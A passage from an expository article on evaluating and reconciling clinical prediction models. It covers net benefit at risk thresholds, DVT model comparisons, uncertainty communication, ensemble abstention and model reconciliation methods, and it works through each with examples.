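*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as doing an unnecessary invasive procedure. If a patient's risk of cancer is *p*, the expected harm of doing nothing is 4*p* and the expected harm of the procedure is 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/5, so the doctor should do the procedure if the risk is above 20%. In general, if a missed case is *k* times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, the threshold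 is 1/(*k* + 1). The 2% threshold for DVT therefore implies that a missed clot is 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan.

Large disagreements can be harmless, as they were for many high-risk patients in the heart attack data, and small ones can be important. It also matters whose threshold it is. If one model puts a woman's risk of ovarian cancer at 8% and another puts it at 30%, they conflict for a clinic that operates at 10%. They don't conflict for a clinic that operates at 5% or at 40%, the lowest and highest thresholds that clinicians gave for ADNEX. (Even then, the woman herself might care a great deal whether her risk was 8% or 30%.)

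Net benefit uses the threshold twice, first to decide whom to treat and then to weigh the two kinds of error. If a model flags TP patients who have the condition and FP patients who do not, out of *n* patients in all, then

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. A model is worth using only if it does better than both treating nobody and treating everybody. Since reasonable people choose different thresholds, researchers often plot net benefit over a range of them, which gives a decision curve. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests relabelling the axes "preference" and "benefit" to make these plots easier to read.

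The formula also shows how much the treatment decision matters for patients with a given true risk. Treating people whose true risk is *p* adds *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), or (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), per person. With a threshold of 10%, failing to treat someone with a true risk of 12% loses about 0.02 true positives, while failing to treat someone with a true risk of 40% loses 0.33, which is 15 times as much. The flip rate counts both mistakes equally, and it tends to be highest for patients near the threshold, where a mistake does the least harm. A high flip rate can therefore make the choice of model look more harmful than it is.

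### Five thrombosis models at a 2% threshold

Yusufujiang and colleagues chose a threshold of 2% for their DVT models because an untreated clot can travel to the lungs and kill the patient. At that threshold, ordinary logistic regression had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.31. It therefore flagged about 1,123 of the 1,146 patients with a clot and about 3,409 of the 4,941 without one. Its net benefit was

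1,123/6,087 − (3,409/6,087) × 0.02/0.98 = 0.184 − 0.011 = 0.173.

The table gives the same calculation for all five models. The counts are approximate because the published sensitivities and specificities have only two decimal places.

| Strategy | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Clots missed | Needless scans avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 23 | 1,532 | 0.173 |
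| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.172 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 206 | 3,706 | 0.150 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.172 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 218 | 4,002 | 0.149 |
| Scan everyone, no model | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.172 |

The three models with an AUC of 0.84 are not equally useful to this clinic, which considers one missed clot a fair exchange for avoiding 49 needless scans. Logistic regression avoids about 67 needless scans per missed clot, so it is better than scanning everyone. The neural network avoids only 18, so the clinic would do better to scan everyone. Ridge regression flags every patient, so using it is the same as scanning everyone.

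Rounding can't explain the network's poor result, but it makes logistic regression's lead over scanning everyone uncertain. The true lead could be from about 0.0003 to 0.0024, and it would disappear if the model missed nine more clots. Yusufujiang and colleagues also tested every model on the patients they had used to fit it, which tends to make models look better than they are, especially flexible ones. On new patients, logistic regression might do no better than scanning everyone.

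The network's results are hard to reconcile. According to the paper, its calibration was good across the range of predicted risks. But its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who had no clot, was 0.95. About 5% of patients with an estimate below 2% therefore had a clot, when a well-calibrated model would have had fewer than 2%. An error of this size at the low end is easy to miss on a calibration plot that runs from 0 to 1. Alternatively, the network's published sensitivity and specificity may have been calculated at a cut-off above 2%. If the problem is calibration, correcting the low estimates might remove most of the network's disadvantage, since it ranks patients about as well as logistic regression does.

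The figures as published imply that the two models give different recommendations for at least 39% of the data set, because logistic regression flags about 4,530 patients and the network about 2,180. If the network flags only patients whom logistic regression also flags, then about 8% of those flagged by logistic regression alone had a clot. That is four times the 2% threshold, so the clinic should scan them. A developer could find the right answer by comparing the models' net benefit at that threshold, but not by comparing their AUCs.

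A higher AUC can also be misleading. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes two models for deciding which men with a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, should have a biopsy. Their AUCs were 0.67 and 0.61, but the model with the higher AUC was somewhat miscalibrated. Neither model had a higher net benefit than giving every man a biopsy unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%, and few men would want to wait for a risk that high.

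### Equally useful models that treat different patients

Ordinary logistic regression and ridge regression have almost the same net benefit, 0.173 and 0.172, but they disagree about every patient whose risk logistic regression puts below 2%. That is about 1,555 people, or 26% of the total. Around 23 of them, or 1.5%, had a clot. This rate is so close to the threshold that scanning the group makes little difference on average, though it could make a very large difference to the 23 patients with clots.

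Barreñada and colleagues argue that benefit to the population is enough to justify using a model. They say people may have to accept that two models can be equally useful even when one recommends treating a particular patient and the other does not. This argument applies only to useful models, which excludes some of the models in their own ovarian cancer experiment.

This seems right as a reason to use either model instead of neither. If both models do better than treating everyone or treating no one, a hospital that rejected both because they disagree would leave its patients worse off on average. But equal net benefit does not rule out a better option than picking one of the two.

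Suppose two models for ovarian cancer have the same net benefit at a 10% threshold, and each flags 100 women whom the other does not. If 15 women in each group have cancer, each group's risk is 15%, which is above the threshold, and a clinic that uses either model alone fails to operate on 100 women who should have surgery. If only five women in each group have cancer, the clinic operates on 100 women who should not have surgery, whichever model it uses. The clinic loses nothing by using a single model only if about ten women in each group have cancer. A hospital with enough past patients could check which case applies.

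Developers seldom know whether two models are exactly equal. Vickers and colleagues argue that developers should choose the model with the higher estimated net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. They compare this to choosing between two buses to a train station. One bus has arrived in time for the train on 70% of trips and the other on 67%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the traveller has to take one of them, so the first is the better choice.

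Waiting for statistical significance could take a very long time. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of 600 men in which a well-calibrated model has a net benefit of 0.167 at a 10% threshold, compared with 0.157 for giving everyone a biopsy. The difference is equivalent to sparing nine in every 100 men a biopsy without missing any more cancers, but it narrowly fails to reach significance. To detect a difference half as large between two models, researchers would need 10,000 to 12,000 men at a 10% threshold, about 50,000 at 7.5%, and many millions at 5%.

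### One patient with several estimates

The same approach works for a single patient. The gain from treating the patient, (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), rises in a straight line with *p*, so a doctor who is unsure of *p* needs only its average. The woman with the swollen leg had estimates of 2.8% from ridge regression and 1.2% from the neural network. If her doctor finds them equally credible, her risk is 2.0%, exactly at the threshold. Including the 1.1% from ordinary logistic regression lowers the average to 1.7%, so she would go home.

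However, her doctor has reasons to give the three estimates different weights. No patient had a ridge regression estimate below 2%, and the network's low estimates appear to be too low. Ordinary logistic regression has the best record near the threshold, since about 1.5% of the patients with estimates below 2% had a clot. This slightly favours sending her home.

Averaging a patient's risk estimates can reverse a recommendation. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was at least 5%. The original model gives him a risk of 5.1%. But when they refitted it to bootstrap samples, his estimates were skewed, with a mean of 4.7%, so based on the mean he should not have the biopsy. Because his risk is so close to his threshold, he would lose little on average by choosing wrongly.

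The hard part is deciding which models to include in the average and how much weight to give each. Bootstrap copies all follow one developer's method, and nobody has a complete list of the other models that reasonable teams might have built.

If the average of the models' estimates is right, their spread does not matter when a choice must be made for one patient. A 4.7% risk is the same gamble for him whether all the models agree on it or their estimates range from 1% to 15%. The spread can matter more to a health service that uses one model for everybody. If the model underestimates the risk for one kind of patient, it will do so for all of them, and their losses will not cancel out. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022) point out in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* that patients, clinicians and the public tend to be risk-averse, and that a health service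 may be unable to recover the cost of introducing a model and later abandoning it. A cautious health service could therefore reasonably prefer a model whose benefit is slightly smaller but more certain.

### What further information would be worth

A doctor can often order another test before deciding on treatment, and the spread of the models' risk estimates helps her judge whether the test would be worthwhile. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that information has value only if it changes the decision.

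Suppose the estimates of 2.8% and 1.2% for the woman with the swollen leg are equally credible, and a further test could show which is correct. If her risk is 2.8%, scanning her gains 0.0082 true positives. If it is 1.2%, she goes home and there is no gain. The test is therefore worth 0.0041 true positives on average, or as much as avoiding a fifth of a needless scan. That might justify a quick extra question, but it would not justify a test as burdensome as the scan. If her two estimates were 20% and 30%, the test would have no value for this decision, because she would have the scan in either case.

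Sadatsafavi and colleagues apply this idea to whole models. They refit a model to bootstrap samples and treat each refitted copy as if it gave the true risks. For each copy, they calculate the net benefit of treating everyone, of using the original model, and of using the "true" risks, then average each over all the copies. The expected value of perfect information is the average net benefit of using the "true" risks minus that of the best option currently available.

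They tested the method on heart attack patients from GUSTO-I, with a risk threshold of 2%. For a model fitted to 1,000 patients, the net benefit was 0.0478 for treating everyone, 0.0484 for using the model and 0.0489 for using the true risks. Knowing the true risks would therefore add 0.0005, equivalent to one extra true positive for every 2,000 patients. This is small, but using the model added only 0.0006 over treating everyone. A model fitted to 250 patients typically added nothing, and for one fitted to all 40,830, knowing the true risks would add less than 0.00001.

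When a model is developed from a small sample, a patient's estimates can vary widely from one bootstrap copy to another with very little harm to patients on average, if most of the variation is far from the threshold. However, the method behind these figures assumes that the developer has chosen a suitable type of model, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues advise caution in using it for machine learning. It also leaves out the value of adding a missing predictor and any differences between the training patients and those at another hospital. It will therefore miss much of the disagreement between models built by different teams.

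Perfect information is never available, so researchers also need to know what a study of a realistic size would be worth. Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024), in *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*, simulate recruiting more patients, refit the model to the larger data set and calculate the expected gain in net benefit. The gain grows with the number of new patients but can't exceed the value of perfect information. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, calculate the expected gain from studies that test an existing model on new patients. These studies don't change the model, but they can help a hospital decide whether to use it.

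### Showing the uncertainty to doctors and patients

A doctor whose software shows only a risk of 1.2% can't tell that the decision is close or that another test might be worth doing. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend that prediction models give the uncertainty of each estimate along with the estimate.

CRASH, the brain injury model, already gives a 95% interval with its risk estimate. For the hypothetical 54-year-old with a 59% risk of death or severe disability, the interval is 48% to 69%. Every figure in that range is high, so the interval makes the estimate more convincing. If it ran from 8% to 89%, the doctor might reasonably doubt whether the model was any help for this patient. IMPACT, another brain injury model, gives no interval, so its users can't tell whether the range around an estimate is narrow or wide.

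Riley and colleagues also suggest reporting how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold. If 60% is below and 40% above, the doctor might look for more information before acting. Riley and colleagues cite a study of cancer patients starting chemotherapy that used this approach to identify patients whose intervals included the threshold. The study also found that estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups, which a single figure for each patient would not have shown.

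Riley and colleagues consulted patient groups, whose members generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One person, whose family member had Ewing sarcoma, a cancer that mostly affects bone, recalled a consultant estimating a 70% chance of survival. This person thought that knowing the uncertainty might have led the family to choose a different treatment, and would certainly have left them better informed. They accepted that others might not want the information, particularly if only one treatment was available. These are the opinions of a few people who volunteered to advise researchers, and other patients may disagree.

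Riley and colleagues do not recommend routinely showing patients the uncertainty. Many people find a single probability hard enough to understand, and an interval adds a second kind of uncertainty. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution because such uncertainty may upset people as well as confuse them. A review by Politi and colleagues concluded that patients' and doctors' reactions may depend on their personal characteristics and values, and on how the information is presented.

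Patients may also draw different conclusions from the same interval. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man has an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. He might decide against a biopsy if he is 85 and has several other illnesses, but worry about the 10% and ask for more tests if he is 40 and healthy. The younger man doesn't have to decide at once, so the wide interval gives him a good reason to ask for more information. If he did have to decide at once, the average risk would still be the right figure to use, and he could allow for having more to lose by choosing a lower threshold.

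A narrow bootstrap interval can be falsely reassuring. When samples were large in the ovarian cancer experiment, most of the disagreement between models came from sources the interval leaves out. Barreñada and colleagues think doctors should acknowledge this wider uncertainty when discussing treatment, but say researchers still need to work out how. A doctor could tell the patient that other good models might give a different figure and that the decision is close.

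Patients might want to see the spread of estimates even if seeing it doesn't improve treatment decisions. An experiment could test whether it does by randomly assigning doctors and patients to see either a single estimate or an estimate with its spread, then comparing the treatments they choose and how well they understand the choice. More anxiety would count against showing the spread, as would more requests for tests, unless the extra tests were useful.

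### Models that recommend treatments directly

A high risk does not always mean that treatment will help, so some models try to predict who will benefit. A common method is to estimate each patient's chance of a good outcome with and without the treatment, then recommend the treatment if the chance is higher with it. The result is called an individualized treatment rule. These rules are harder to check than risk estimates because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment.

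*Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?* (Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 methods of building such rules on data from two randomized trials. The first, the International Stroke Trial, tested aspirin in 19,435 patients. The researchers split the data by hospital, using two-thirds to build the rules and the rest to estimate what share of patients would be alive and independent after six months if doctors followed each rule.

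One rule recommended aspirin for 89.8% of patients and another for 11.4%, so the two must have given opposite advice for at least 78%. The estimated share of good outcomes was almost the same under both rules, at 39.9% and 40.0%. Most of the other rules also disagreed considerably about whom to treat, except those that used closely related methods.

The trial contained little evidence that aspirin helped some kinds of patient more than others. Differences in treatment effect between patients accounted for only 0.7% of the predictive information in the model. The estimated share of good outcomes was 39.6% if everyone took aspirin and 38.0% if nobody did. Most of the rules did no better than giving aspirin to the same number of patients at random. When there is so little to find, different methods will pick up different chance patterns. Only five of the 22 rules had a higher estimated share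 of good outcomes than giving aspirin to everyone, and apart from one pair of methods that produced the same rule, the improvement was less than half a percentage point. The sensible response to the disagreement is not to use most of these rules.

The second trial, CRASH-3, tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in 9,072 patients with head injuries. One method recommended the drug for everybody and another for nobody. Survival differed little between the methods' treatment rules, but two related methods were much better than the rest at identifying who would benefit. They mainly selected patients with moderate injuries and reactive pupils, in line with the trial's findings. Some methods may therefore miss real variation in treatment effects that others detect.

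In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) checked rules for aspirin by applying 17 methods to the International Stroke Trial and a second large trial, from China, with 21,106 patients. No method was consistently reliable, either on held-out patients from the same trial or on patients from the other one. The differences in benefit that the methods found in the training data did not reappear in the test data, even when both came from the same population. This makes it more likely that the disagreements over aspirin were mostly noise.

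### Whether patients would be healthier

Net benefit also doesn't measure whether using a model makes patients healthier. It counts each correctly flagged patient as a gain, on the assumption that treatment helps her. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this kind of assumption fails. A hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients who are likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients. Those with fast-growing tumours die even sooner, and the model's predictions look just as accurate as before.

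This hypothetical example shows why two models with equal scores could have different effects on health. Both might flag the same number of patients who will become ill, but one might flag more patients whom treatment can help. This difference might not appear in past records, because doctors made their decisions without either model.

Yusufujiang et al. and Barreñada et al. measured how often competing models would change a recommendation. Neither team followed patients to find out whether treatment guided by one model led to better outcomes than treatment guided by another. Bouvier et al. came closer to answering that question because they had outcomes from patients whose treatment was assigned at random, but no doctor in those trials was following the treatment rules.

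In a trial comparing two models, patients who would receive the same care under either model provide no information about which is better. It would be more efficient to recruit only patients whose care would differ and randomly assign each to the care recommended by one model or the other. Even then, the trial might have to be very large, because only about 1.5% of the patients whom ordinary logistic regression and ridge regression classified differently had a clot, and not all of those would have come to harm without a scan.

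## Combining models, abstaining and selecting for stability

A hospital with several equally accurate models can average their estimates, or accept a prediction only when the models agree and pass the remaining patients to a clinician. If it can run only one model, its developer can choose the most stable method, or use the patients on whom two models differ to correct both models.

### Averaging the estimated risks

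The simplest remedy is to average all the models' estimates for the patient. The patient whose ten estimates ran from 6% to 22% has an average of 12.7%, so she would be offered surgery at a 10% threshold, although three of the ten estimates are below it. If the models differ only in their random seeds, another ten would give her a slightly different average, but averages of ten vary only about a third as much as single estimates. Roughly 3% of such averages would fall below 10%, compared with 30% of the single estimates.

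Averaging also tends to improve accuracy. If *M* models give a patient risks *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*M*</sub>, with mean *p̄*, and *y* is 1 if she has the disease and 0 if not, then

(*p̄* − *y*)² = (1/*M*) Σ (*p*<sub>*m*</sub> − *y*)² − (1/*M*) Σ (*p*<sub>*m*</sub> − *p̄*)².

For each patient, the squared error of the averaged prediction equals the mean squared error of the individual models' predictions minus the variance of those predictions. The averaged prediction therefore never has a worse Brier score than the mean of the models' scores, though it can have a worse one than the best model. Averaging reduces error most for the patients on whom the models disagree most.

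Averaging requires the hospital to run and maintain several models, which is easy for regressions but demanding for large image networks. It also removes only the kind of variation present among the models being averaged. In the simulation with 500 training patients, averaging over seeds would have left almost all of the networks' risk range, because most of it came from the sample. An average that includes a badly calibrated model, such as the ridge regression for DVT, also includes part of that model's error, so a developer should check calibration before averaging.

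Bayesian model averaging is a more principled version that gives better-supported models more weight. The patient's risk is Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*p*<sub>*k*</sub>, where the weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability that model *k* is the true one, given the data. By Bayes' theorem, this weight is proportional to the model's prior probability times the probability it assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

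With many patients, these weights become extreme. Suppose two equally complex models start with equal weights, and their average log loss on the 6,087 DVT patients differs by 0.001, which few developers would notice. The total difference is about 6.1, so the better model gets e<sup>6.1</sup>, or about 440, times the weight. That would make sense if one model were exactly true, but all clinical models are approximations, so equal weights, though cruder, may well be safer.

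### Requiring every model to agree

Lockfisch and colleagues tested a stricter rule on their medical image networks. They drew ensembles of two, five or ten networks of the same design and accepted a diagnosis only if every network gave it. Otherwise the ensemble abstained, and in a clinic a doctor would then read the image.

Larger ensembles had lower coverage, the share of images that receive a diagnosis. Accuracy on the covered images generally rose, though much less for images that most copies got wrong. As an ensemble grows, an image's chance of receiving a diagnosis falls at a rate that depends on how the 50 copies split. For a typical unstable ultrasound image, with a split of 44 to six, two random copies agree 78% of the time, five agree 51% and ten agree 24%. Even if only one copy in 50 dissents, a ten-copy ensemble abstains 20% of the time, so whether a doctor reads that image depends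 on which ten copies the hospital happened to train.

Lockfisch and colleagues also checked whether a second ensemble of the same size would confirm the first one's predictions. The table gives the percentage of images on which it did, first for single networks and then for ensembles of ten. For ensembles, the percentage is based only on images that the first ensemble covered.

| Data set | ResNet50 | GC ViT | EfficientNetB2 | ConvNeXt |
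|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | 95.9 → 97.5 | 93.3 → 95.9 | 95.9 → 97.6 | 96.4 → 97.7 |
| Blood cells | 99.3 → 99.4 | 99.1 → 99.3 | 99.4 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 99.7 |
| Breast ultrasound | 90.0 → 87.9 | 91.2 → 93.5 | 89.4 → 87.0 | 92.9 → 93.7 |
| Retinal scans | 94.6 → 96.2 | 94.0 → 96.2 | 95.3 → 97.0 | 95.9 → 97.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 96.7 → 97.8 | 96.0 → 97.2 | 97.3 → 98.5 | 97.1 → 98.3 |

Agreement rose in 18 of the 20 settings and fell for two designs on breast ultrasound. In nearly all the unconfirmed cases behind these falls, the second ensemble almost certainly abstained rather than contradicting the first. Two unanimous groups of ten can give opposite diagnoses only if at least ten of the 50 copies favour each diagnosis. Even with a 25–25 split, that would happen about once in 400,000 draws.

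### Scores that count only the covered cases

Suppose half of 1,000 ultrasound images are stable and the other half each have a 44–6 split. Two separate ensembles of ten would give the same diagnosis for about 519 images. Exactly one ensemble would abstain on about 204, and both would abstain on about 277. They would almost never contradict each other.

Each ensemble gives a prediction for about 621 images, so counting the other's abstentions as failures to agree gives an agreement of 519/621, or 84%. This is close to the 87% in the table for EfficientNetB2, and it understates how well the rule prevents conflicting diagnoses. Excluding every image on which either ensemble abstained gives 100%, which is too favorable, because an ensemble that abstained on nearly every image could score just as well. Reporting the shares of agreement, contradiction and abstention separately would be clearer.

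Accuracy on covered cases can overstate an ensemble's benefit in the same way. Suppose a single model is right about 890 of 1,000 patients. An ensemble abstains on 300 of them and is right about 670 of the other 700, or 96%. If the single model is also right about 670 of those 700, the ensemble's higher accuracy comes only from setting aside 300 harder patients. The single model would have classified 220 of those 300 correctly, or 73%.

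### What happens to the deferred patients

Whether patients benefit in this example depends on how well clinicians do with the other 300.

| Clinicians' accuracy on the 300 deferred patients | Errors among them | Errors among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 60 |
| 73% | 80 | 110 |
| 60% | 120 | 150 |

The single model makes 110 errors, so deferral reduces errors only if doctors are right about more than 73% of the deferred patients. Doctors who are usually right 90% of the time might fall short of that, since the blurred or unusual images that networks disagree on may be hard for people too. If they were right about only 60%, the hospital would pay for 300 extra readings and end up with 40 more errors. But a doctor may be able to examine the patient or order another test, which the networks can't do.

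Lockfisch and colleagues did not have clinicians read the deferred images. Before adopting the rule, a hospital could ask its own doctors to read a sample of past disputed cases without seeing the outcomes. If the doctors did worse than the majority vote, the hospital could give them the vote as advice.

Abstaining when the models disagree does not catch errors that they all share. On the chest X-rays, the networks were wrong on about 17% of the findings, but two copies disagreed on only about 3% to 4%. By the formula for shared errors, the copies shared roughly nine-tenths of their errors, compared with 54–72% on breast ultrasound. Requiring a unanimous vote would therefore let most of the errors on the chest X-rays through.

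The labels may be part of the cause. Where the training data marked a finding as uncertain, the team counted it as present for three of the diseases and absent for the rest. Every copy learned from those labels and started from almost the same weights. Adding copies would not reveal a mistake that came from the labels, but having radiologists check a sample of the unanimous cases could.

### A statistical test for the vote

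If all copies of a model must agree, a single disagreeing copy can block a diagnosis. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) use a significance test instead. They train copies with different random seeds and count the votes for the two most popular classes. They then calculate the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly. If it is 5% or less, the ensemble returns the class with the most votes, and otherwise it abstains.

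Black and colleagues tried this on seven data sets, including ones on warfarin dosing, epileptic seizures and images of colon tissue. The table shows the smallest majority that passes the test and how often the ensembles abstained.

| Copies | Smallest majority | Warfarin | Seizures | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9–1 | 5.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 12–3 | 3.7% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
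| 20 | 15–5 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Five copies always abstain because even a 5–0 vote isn't significant. Five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

The test ensures that, for any patient, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a different answer from the one most copies would give. In the experiments, no two ensembles returned different classes for the same case, but for 9.8% of the warfarin patients, at least two of the 24 single networks disagreed. Removing one case from the training data also caused conflicts on 4.2% of the colon tissue images, slightly more than changing the seed did (3.7%).

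The guarantee covers what other copies would answer, not whether the answer is correct. An ordinary vote of ten warfarin networks was right for 68.8% of patients and wrong for 31.2%. With the test, the ensemble abstained for 5.0% of patients, was right for 66.0% and was wrong for 29.0%. Abstention removed only about two of the 31 percentage points of error. The seed was a minor problem for these patients compared with the networks' poor accuracy.

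Adding copies also leads to more abstentions under the unanimity rule but fewer under the test, where smaller majorities become significant. With 1,000 copies, a split of 532 to 468 would pass the test, and the patient would get a diagnosis with no warning that 47% of the copies disagreed. A hospital that wants to flag disputed cases would do better to require a fixed majority, say 90%, and train enough copies to estimate each patient's split well.

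Votes also ignore how high the estimated risks are. If nine models estimate a patient's risk at 9% and one estimates it at 30%, the vote at a 10% threshold is 9–1 against surgery and passes the test. The average is 11.1%, which favours surgery if the ten estimates are equally credible. When models give usable probabilities, the average is a better basis for treatment decisions than the vote, which is more useful as a warning.

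### Choosing the most stable method

A hospital that can run only one model may prefer a stable one. The developer can't measure stability from a single fitted model, so she has to compare methods of fitting. She refits the model with each method on bootstrap samples and with new seeds, discards the methods with clearly lower net benefit, and keeps the one whose refitted models have the lowest flip rate near the threshold. This may take 200 refits per method, but the hospital then has only one model to maintain.

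Simpler methods are often more stable, as the random forest with shallower trees was in the heart attack data. But the larger image networks were more stable on the tasks where they were also more accurate.

Choosing a model for stability alone would lead to a useless one. A formula that gave every patient with a swollen leg a 19% risk of DVT would be almost perfectly stable, but doctors who followed it would send everyone for a scan.

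Reasonable models carry a less obvious danger. For example, a patient might have a true risk of 12% at a clinic that uses a 10% risk threshold. Copies of a flexible model give her 12% on average, with a standard deviation of five points, while copies of a simpler model average 8%, with a standard deviation of one point. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so it is 0 + 25 = 25 squared percentage points for the flexible model and 16 + 1 = 17 for the simpler one.

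The simpler model is better by this measure and much more stable. But if the estimates follow a bell curve, about 98% of its copies would wrongly put her below the threshold, compared with 34% of the flexible model's copies. Its flip rate for her is 0.04, against 0.45 for the flexible model, because nearly all of its copies are wrong in the same direction, as they would be for every patient like her.

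Averaging copies of the flexible model could reduce the variation without adding that bias. But the developer has only one real sample, so averaging bootstrap copies cannot remove all the variation caused by which patients that sample included. Before choosing the simpler model, she should check its calibration for patients near the threshold, where a bias of four points could change treatment.

### Correcting two models where they differ

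Averaging two models ignores what happened to the patients on whom they differed. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, by Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein, uses those outcomes to correct the models. The developer first chooses how large a gap between two estimates counts as a disagreement, ε, and what share of patients may remain in dispute, α. She then applies both models to fresh patients and repeats these steps:

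1. Find the patients whose two estimates differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than α of the total.
2. Divide them into those for whom the first model's estimate is higher and those for whom the second model's is higher.
3. In each group, compare each model's average estimate with the observed frequency of the disease.
4. Find the model and group with the largest error, measured as the group's share of all patients times the squared gap from the observed frequency. Add the gap to that model's estimates for everyone in the group.

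For example, suppose models A and B give risk estimates within five points of each other for 900 of 1,000 fresh patients. For each of the other 100, A estimates a risk of 15% and B estimates 5%, and 12 of these 100 turn out to have the disease. A's estimates are three points too high on average and B's are seven points too low, so the procedure adds seven points to B's, raising them to 12%. This lowers B's Brier score by 0.1 × 0.07², or 0.00049. The two models' estimates for these patients now differ by only three points, so the procedure stops. If patients are treated when their estimated risk is above 10%, these 100 would have gone untreated under B's original estimates but would now be treated under either model.

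Each correction improves a model's Brier score on the data used, so the process has to end. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. Marx and colleagues found conflicting models that couldn't be improved because they considered only linear classifiers, and a corrected model may no longer be linear. A corrected model is also less convenient to use, because the hospital has to keep running both original models to know which patients need the correction.

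The patients must be new, because both models fit their own training data too well, and there must be enough of them. With 12 cases among 100 patients, the true frequency could be between about 6% and 20%, so the corrected figure of 12% is uncertain. The number of patients needed for the formal guarantee grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²). If α is 5% and ε is five percentage points, this expression equals 3.2 million, before constants and logarithmic terms. This is a worst-case figure, and the procedure can work with far fewer patients.

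The corrected risks can also be wrong for individual patients even when the models agree. If 50 of the 100 disputed patients had a risk of 2% and the other 50 a risk of 22%, the group's frequency would still be 12%. Both models would then recommend surgery for 50 patients who should not have it, and comparing the models would not reveal the mistake.

The models' predictions may still conflict for some patients. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein suggest sending these patients to a panel of experts, which is practical if there are few of them, or using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person. The second option suits parole decisions better than surgery, because an unnecessary operation and a missed cancer both harm the patient.

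In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on data about income, credit, crime and similar topics. It always finished within seven rounds, and the disagreement nearly always fell to zero. However, they counted only gaps of more than 20 percentage points as disagreements, so two models that gave a patient 1% and 20% would have counted as agreeing. That is too coarse for a clinic with a threshold of 2% or 10%. They mention an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes models agree on the best action, which is closer to what a clinic needs.

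To combine more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconciled two, kept one of the resulting models, reconciled it with a third, and so on. This gave a Brier score 0.032 better than a majority vote but 0.130 worse than plain averaging. Reconciliation was more robust to bad models. Replacing two or three models with random predictors made a majority vote perform badly, while the reconciled model held up until no real models were left. The models in these experiments were rather weak, with accuracies of 65–70%, even on income data where the networks of Black and colleagues reached 84%.

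### Reconciling a whole set of models

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) adapts reconciliation to sets of 25 models of several types. Its pairwise method starts with the models that are furthest apart and finds the patients for whom one gives clearly higher risks than the other. It corrects whichever model has the worse Brier score for those patients. The correction is midway between the change needed to match the observed frequency and the change needed to match the original average of all 25 models. In the example above, if that average was 10%, these changes would raise model B's estimate by seven and five points, so the correction would raise it by six. The method keeps a correction only if it improves the Brier score.

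They tested this on four data sets, about income, rearrest, moving house and commuting. The share of people whose predictions from two models differed by more than five points fell by 91% to almost 100%. Accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than with a plain average of the 25 models. The largest gain was on the commuting data, where the best single model did equally well.

Haghighat and colleagues also propose local patching, which corrects one model at a time. For each new person, it finds similar people with known outcomes and checks whether the model's estimates for them are mostly too high or too low. If so, it shifts the new person's estimate by the average size of those errors, unless that would worsen the Brier score among the similar people. Used alone, patching reduced disagreement by 19–40% but lowered accuracy on all four data sets.

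Patching could cause serious harm in a clinic. In the experiments, it relied on five similar people. Suppose a patient and her five nearest neighbours all have a correctly estimated risk of 10%. There is a 59% chance that none of the five has the disease, in which case every estimate looks ten percentage points too high and patching would reduce her estimated risk to zero. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that five neighbours are probably too few.

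Their evidence that patching improves predictions locally is also weak. They measured the average absolute gap between a person's estimate and the outcomes of 30 similar people, which can favor a wrong estimate over the correct one. If six of the 30 have the disease, the correct estimate of 20% scores 0.32, while an estimate of zero gets a better score of 0.20. By this measure, a plain majority vote beat all of their methods on every data set.

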